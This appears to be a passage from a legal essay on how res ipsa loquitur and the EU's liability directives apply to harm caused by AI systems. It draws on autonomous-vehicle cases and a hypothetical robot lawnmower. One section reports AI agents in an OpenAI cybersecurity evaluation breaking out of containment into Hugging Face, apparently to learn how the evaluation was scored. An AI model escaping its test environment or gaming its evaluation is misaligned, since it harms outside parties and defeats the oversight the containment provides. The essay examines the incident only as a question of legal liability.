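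Courts also have to decide what to compare an AI system's performance with. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. After watching dashcam footage, the local police chief said that no human could have reacted in time. But the car had radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and neither needs daylight. Federal investigators later blamed Uber's software. Casey uses the case to warn against judging robots by human abilities. Jurors' common experience may mislead them in such cases, and a claimant may need an expert to explain what the system should have been able to detect.

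Engineers can rerun software after an accident, which they cannot do with a flour barrel's fall. If the company has kept the version involved and its inputs, an expert can replay the accident thousands of times with small changes and measure how often the system fails. That would give the failure rate of only that system, so the court would still need to know how often a carefully developed system fails in the same conditions.

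Selbst raises a similar difficulty about the malfunction doctrine. Developers cannot test for every possible bug, so a court that treated each bug as a defect would in effect impose strict liability. But a court can instead ask whether the particular bug was of a kind that reasonable testing would ordinarily have caught, and the answer will sometimes be yes.

### Several hands on one system

Casey has a sensible test for who was in control of a vehicle. If the system was performing the relevant task at the crucial moment and no human was expected to step in, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. The official level of automation matters less. On this test, Brown was responsible for his Tesla because he had to supervise Autopilot, and Cruise was responsible for the car that hit Nilsson. The test does not settle every dispute. In *Huang v. Tesla*, which Dickinson discusses, a Tesla on Autopilot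 steered into a highway barrier and killed its driver. The claimants blamed the design, while Tesla blamed the driver's inattention.

Other AI systems involve more parties. One company may train a diagnostic model, another may build it into hospital software, the hospital may choose when the software raises an alarm, and a doctor may accept or ignore its advice. Duffourc and Gerke warn that it will not always be possible to link a harmful output to the actions of anyone legally responsible. Each defendant can blame the others, and the claimant may be unable to rule any of them out.

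*Escola* offers a partial answer, because the bottler was liable for a bottle that had left its control but that nobody had since damaged. A developer is in a similar position if the hospital using its model has not altered it. The case against the developer is stronger if it can still change the model through remote updates after the sale. But if the hospital has retrained the model on its own patients' records, the developer can argue that somebody else altered the product.

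A claimant might also sue everyone together, as Ybarra did. The analogy is imperfect because Ybarra's doctors and nurses were all caring for one unconscious patient and could be expected to know what had happened in the room. A software company may know nothing about how a doctor used its product, and the doctor will know little about how the company trained it. The case for making all the defendants explain themselves is stronger when they share records, or when a contract gives one of them the right to inspect the others' work.

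### Whose conduct, and by what standard

Negligence concerns what people do, so a court has to decide whose decisions it is judging. Selbst notes that most research on AI and tort law has focused on the makers of autonomous vehicles, although much of the AI in use advises a human who then decides. A doctor who follows a system's recommendation still owes the patient reasonable care. But developers often build such systems to find patterns that humans cannot see, so the doctor may have no way of telling a correct recommendation from a mistaken one. People are not liable in negligence for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care. If the doctor behaved reasonably, res ipsa loquitur cannot establish that the doctor was negligent, and the patient would have to bring a claim against the hospital or the developer.

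Selbst also worries that moving all such cases into product liability could let professionals escape their duties by buying a more sophisticated computer. That seems right, but the person nearest the patient is not necessarily the one most likely to have been careless. A hospital that never tested a system on its own patients may be more at fault than the doctor it told to use the system.

Nilsson's complaint suggests a different approach, which is to judge the car as if it were a driver. Michigan law already treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver when deciding whether a vehicle has broken traffic laws. If a court took the same view of negligence, a log showing that the car swerved into an occupied lane might prove the breach directly, without any inference that an engineer had been careless. This change of standard would achieve most of what Casey wants from res ipsa loquitur.

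A standard based on averages would have the opposite effect. Dickinson describes a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all humans and AI systems that do the same task. This avoids any inquiry into the software, but one accident is weak evidence of a system's average performance. A system with a good overall record would count as reasonable even when it did something absurd, so the accident alone could no longer support an inference of negligence.

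English courts have dealt with a related problem in surgery. In *Thomas v. Curley*, a patient's bile duct was injured some distance from the site of an uncomplicated gallbladder operation, and the Court of Appeal held that this called for an explanation. The court said it was not applying res ipsa loquitur, although its reasoning closely resembled it. In *Ratcliffe v. Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority*, the same court accepted that a defendant who cannot explain an injury may still win by showing that it took all reasonable care.

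For AI, *Ratcliffe* may matter more. A hospital might defeat the claim without explaining the failure if it could show that it chose an approved system, tested it, trained its staff and monitored the results. This is fair to a careful hospital, but patients with similar injuries could get different results depending on how much the judge thinks reasonable care requires. English judges have so much discretion here that a lawyer would struggle to tell a patient whether a claim was worth bringing.

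### When the defendant holds the logs

Casey assumes that the robot's record will be available, but it was hard to obtain in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla said that it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert for the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for about $243 million.

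The claims that reached the jury concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so *Benavides* is not a decision on res ipsa loquitur. It is still a useful test of Casey's argument, because the claimants got the data only by examining a physical car. Someone harmed by a chatbot or a diagnostic system that runs on a company's servers has nothing comparable to examine, and the only log may belong to the defendant.

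A court can order the company to hand over the log only if the log exists. When a party to a US federal case loses electronic data that it should have kept, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the data was unfavourable, but only if the judge finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data and was not merely careless. A company that never recorded the data may have lost nothing that it had a duty to keep. In *St. John*, Selna treated the missing software record as inconclusive, so the claim survived but the missing record did not count against Toyota.

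A company may be better off with poor records. Casey expects manufacturers to keep good ones because most recordings will clear them, but that expectation is more reasonable for cars that other drivers often hit than for a system whose failures are mostly its own. A rebuttable presumption would strengthen the incentive to keep records, since a company without them would struggle to produce evidence against it. European legislators have tried to address the same problem through duties to disclose evidence.

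### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Control would be much easier to show here than for a product in a customer's hands, because the agents and the evaluation were both OpenAI's and no driver, doctor or hospital was using the agents.

It is harder to say whether such an event ordinarily results from negligence, because too few have occurred to compare. A claimant could make the question easier by focusing on the containment. Isolating a risky test is meant to protect outsiders even if the agents inside behave badly, so when outsiders are harmed, suspicion falls on the people who set up the isolation, whatever the agents' reasons. That suspicion is not conclusive, because very capable agents might defeat careful precautions, and a court would need expert evidence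 about how often that happens.

But a claimant may not need the inference. The independent evaluator METR investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined it, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state can try to prove this particular alleged failing directly from records of what OpenAI knew and which precautions it took. Res ipsa loquitur would be more useful to a claimant who could not obtain those records.

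## Presumptions in European law

European legislators have tried to help claimants when the defendant holds the records, or when no record explains the failure. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, which are laws that each member state must write into its own legal system. The AI Liability Directive dealt with fault, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive deals with defects, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

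A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A robot lawnmower uses a camera and a trained model to recognise people, and should stop its blade when anyone is near. It drives up to a six-year-old girl sitting in plain view on the grass, keeps cutting, and injures her foot. The mower keeps no record of what its software detected, and the maker's engineers cannot explain why it did not stop.

### Fault: the AI Liability Directive

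The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault, meaning intentional or negligent wrongdoing. The girl would have to prove that the maker was at fault, that this fault made the software miss her, and that the software's failure led to her injury. The proposal would mainly have helped her prove the link between the maker's fault and the software's failure. It offered much less help in proving the fault itself, which is what a court infers under res ipsa loquitur.

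The only presumption of fault was in Article 3, on disclosure of evidence. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, on which the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes extra requirements. A court could order a system's provider or user to hand over relevant evidence if the claimant presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. Someone who had not yet sued could also apply, once the provider or user had refused a direct request. The order had to be necessary and proportionate, and the court had to consider trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, but the defendant could rebut this presumption.

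Article 3 might not help the girl. It would apply only if her mower counted as high-risk. Even then, the maker could comply by handing over everything it had, and the court could not presume fault merely because the mower had recorded nothing. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but Article 4 did not list a failure to keep logs among the breaches that would count as a provider's fault.

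Article 4 contained the presumption of causation. A court would presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the fault was a breach of a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
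- The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

For a provider of a high-risk system, the only breaches of the AI Act that counted as fault concerned training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and failure to correct or recall a system that broke the rules. The court would then presume the link unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove it. With other AI systems, the claimant could rely on a wider range of duties, but the court could presume the link only if it found that proving it would be excessively difficult. Private users also had some protection, so the presumption would not apply to the girl's father if he had simply switched the mower on.

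If the family's lawyers discovered that the maker had trained the mower only on pictures of adults, in breach of a duty meant to prevent injuries, they would have proved fault. Such training could easily make a mower worse at recognising children, so the court could presume that it did, as long as the other conditions held. The maker could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the injury, for example by retraining the model on pictures of children, reconstructing the accident, and finding that the mower still does not stop.

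Article 4 of the proposal would not have helped a claimant whose lawyers found nothing wrong with the training or testing, however strange the accident. The European Commission made clear that the claimant had to prove fault under the ordinary national rules. The plaintiff in *Byrne v Boadle* could not have used Article 4 either, because he did not know what Boadle's men had done. A national court could still have inferred fault under its own law, because the proposal left in place national rules that were more generous to claimants.

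The proposal also left out cases in which an AI system only advises a human, who then decides. The Commission thought harm in these cases was no more difficult to trace than harm without AI. This seems too optimistic, given Selbst's point that a doctor may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### Defects: the Product Liability Directive

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the girl does not have to prove fault. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive defines products to include software, so European courts do not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, a question that still divides US lawyers.

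The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 9, which applies to every kind of product, requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has sued and made the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, much as in the other proposal. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could matter a great deal when the evidence is a trained model. The defendant may also request evidence from the claimant.

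Article 10 adds five rebuttable presumptions.

| What the claimant must show | What the court presumes | What the mower's maker might answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | It disclosed all it had, or other evidence shows that the mower was safe |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The mower complied, or the rule has another purpose |
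| An obvious malfunction caused the damage, during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect | The mower worked properly, or somebody had tampered with it |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Something else caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both | Proof is not that difficult, or another explanation is more likely |

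The girl's best argument is obvious malfunction. A mower that keeps cutting with a child in plain view in front of it has obviously malfunctioned, and a child's presence on a lawn is an ordinary circumstance. Her family must still prove what happened, perhaps through a neighbour who saw it. The rule closely resembles the US malfunction doctrine, but the court must presume the defect, whereas a US jury may decline to infer one. The rule would not have resolved the dispute in *St. John*, where Toyota denied that the car had malfunctioned at all.

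To establish causation, the girl can argue that a cut foot is a typical injury from a mower that does not stop for people. The text refers to damage typical of "the defect in question", which is hard to apply if nobody knows what the defect was. A court could reasonably describe the defect by what the mower failed to do, without identifying a line of code. Otherwise claimants could not use the presumption in the cases where they most need it. The girl hardly needs it, because she has already proved that the malfunction caused her injury.

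The maker can rebut the presumption by proving, for instance, that somebody had covered the camera. Evidence that the maker designed and tested the mower carefully does not help by itself, whereas a defendant who proves due care defeats a claim based on res ipsa loquitur. Article 10 does not specify how much evidence a rebuttal requires, so national courts may differ on whether the maker must persuade the judge or only raise a serious doubt.

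Article 11 also gives the maker separate defences, which it must prove. The maker can ordinarily escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But that defence does not cover defects in software the maker still controls, and a maker that can send the mower updates has control. Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder to prove when the failure is unexplained, because the maker would have to show that a defect was undiscoverable without knowing what it was. Member states may restrict this defence or, if their law already excludes it, keep the exclusion.

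Blaming the father would probably not help the manufacturer much. Under Article 13, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The injured person's own fault can reduce it, but few courts would find a six-year-old much at fault for sitting on a lawn.

### A loss without an injury

In a variation on the accident, the mower drives through a hedge onto a tennis court and stops there with its blade running. It touches nobody and damages nothing, but a self-employed coach has to cancel a day's lessons and loses €400.

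The coach has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, even if everyone agrees the mower was defective. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. Lost income is recoverable only when it results from harm that the article covers, so the coach could recover the same €400 if the mower had cut the coach's foot and the injury had caused the loss.

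The AI Liability Directive had no such list. The European Commission meant it to cover any type of damage and any type of victim, including companies. But the coach would have found it hard to use, because national law would have decided whether a purely financial loss deserved compensation, and the coach would have had to prove fault. The breached duty also had to be one directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. A duty to make mowers recognise children is intended to prevent injuries to their feet, so it would not have met this condition for the coach's lost fees.

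People wrongly refused a job or a loan would have had a better case, because rules against discrimination are meant to prevent that kind of harm. These people probably lost more from the withdrawal than anyone physically injured by a machine.

### How difficult is "excessively difficult"?

Obvious malfunction would be harder to prove if the girl had run out from behind a hedge, since a mower without a defect might not have stopped in time either. She would then need the last presumption in Article 10, which depends on "excessive difficulties". The article mentions technical or scientific complexity as a cause of such difficulties but does not define "excessive". Judges could reasonably disagree if the maker argued that an expert could replay the accident on an identical mower and the family argued that this would cost more than the claim is worth.

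The vagueness of the difficulty test is a problem for companies trying to buy insurance, but the harm is limited because claimants must show that a defect or a causal link is likely, as well as difficult to prove. A flexible test can also adapt if engineers learn to explain failures that nobody can explain today.

The requirement of likelihood is open to the opposite criticism, that the presumption gives claimants very little. If a court decides facts on the balance of probabilities, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely has arguably proved it already. The presumption helps claimants more in a country such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact, not just find it probable.

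The presumption could make a maker pay for an injury that its product probably did not cause. Suppose the judge thinks it 60% likely that the mower was defective and 60% likely that, if it was, the defect caused the injury. The probability that a defect caused the injury is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If the judge considers causation on the assumption that there was a defect, both are "likely", and the maker may be liable. If the judge asks instead whether a defect caused the injury, all things considered, the answer is no. The wording seems to allow either approach. The second is better, because the first would let a claimant win on two conclusions that are each likely but probably not both true.

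According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Boston Scientific* (2015) that pacemakers from a group with a significantly higher than normal failure rate could count as defective, without patients having to prove that their own device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case, the court let national judges rely on "serious, specific and consistent" presumptions about defect and causation even without a scientific consensus. The girl's family could try to extend *Boston Scientific* if the same model of mower had hurt unusually many children. The argument suits software because mowers of the same model normally run the same software, but it would not help the family of the first child injured.

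### The withdrawal and the attempt at revival

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the AI Liability Directive. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported that the Commission saw "No foreseeable agreement" and would consider whether to propose something else. The withdrawal became formal on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. That December, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court.

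Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the proposal, blamed industry lobbying for its withdrawal. He also denied that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary, because the Act aims to prevent harm and the directive would have applied after harm occurred. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* records his warning of a "Wild West". The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* said businesses would get "legal roulette" instead of clarity.

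Parliament had never been united behind the proposal. In May 2025 its Internal Market Committee rejected the text as premature by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*.

In 2022 the Commission gave reasons to think the AI Act is not enough. It pointed out that the Act's requirements do not compensate anyone, and warned that without common liability rules companies would face 27 different national regimes. It estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. These arguments did not win the majority among national governments that the directive needed to pass.

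The dispute returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela again blamed the governments, citing "a big reluctance by the Council", where they vote (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. The parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were split (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate that Act, had already answered this point in an interview, saying that fines punish companies without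 compensating victims.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies the same rule to software as to phone chargers when they cause physical injury. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. Her comparison is out of date for physical injuries, and reviving the AI Liability Directive would not extend the product liability rule to other kinds of harm, because claimants would have to prove fault.

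Van Sparrentak also demands a law that covers the testing and development of AI, which would address a clearer gap. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive after OpenAI's agents broke in, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of Parliament raised such gaps after the recent incidents.

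The withdrawn presumptions do not seem to have gone too far, since the main one, in Article 4, applied only to a defendant already shown or presumed to be at fault. In the Commission's consultation, most businesses had called liability without fault disproportionate and warned against a complete shift of the burden of proof, but the proposal contained neither. Consumer organisations and academic institutions had strongly supported liability without fault, backed by compulsory insurance. That would have helped people harmed by an AI system that failed for unknown reasons, whom Article 4 mostly would not have helped.

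### Which countries, and which products

At least four member states have passed laws to apply the Product Liability Directive. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which listed twelve other states with draft legislation. One of these, Germany, passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Others may have followed during the autumn. Austria will almost certainly be late, because its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so an injured Austrian will generally have to rely on the old law until the new one passes.

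The new rules apply to products that enter the market or go into service from 9 December 2026 onwards, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but it contains neither the duty to disclose nor the five presumptions. The date is difficult to apply to software that a company keeps changing, and courts may have to decide when an updated chatbot becomes a new product. The date is easier to apply to a lawnmower, because the rules depend on when the maker or importer first supplied that particular mower for distribution or use in the EU. A mower that reached a shop in November 2026 therefore falls under the old rules, even if the girl's father bought it the following spring.
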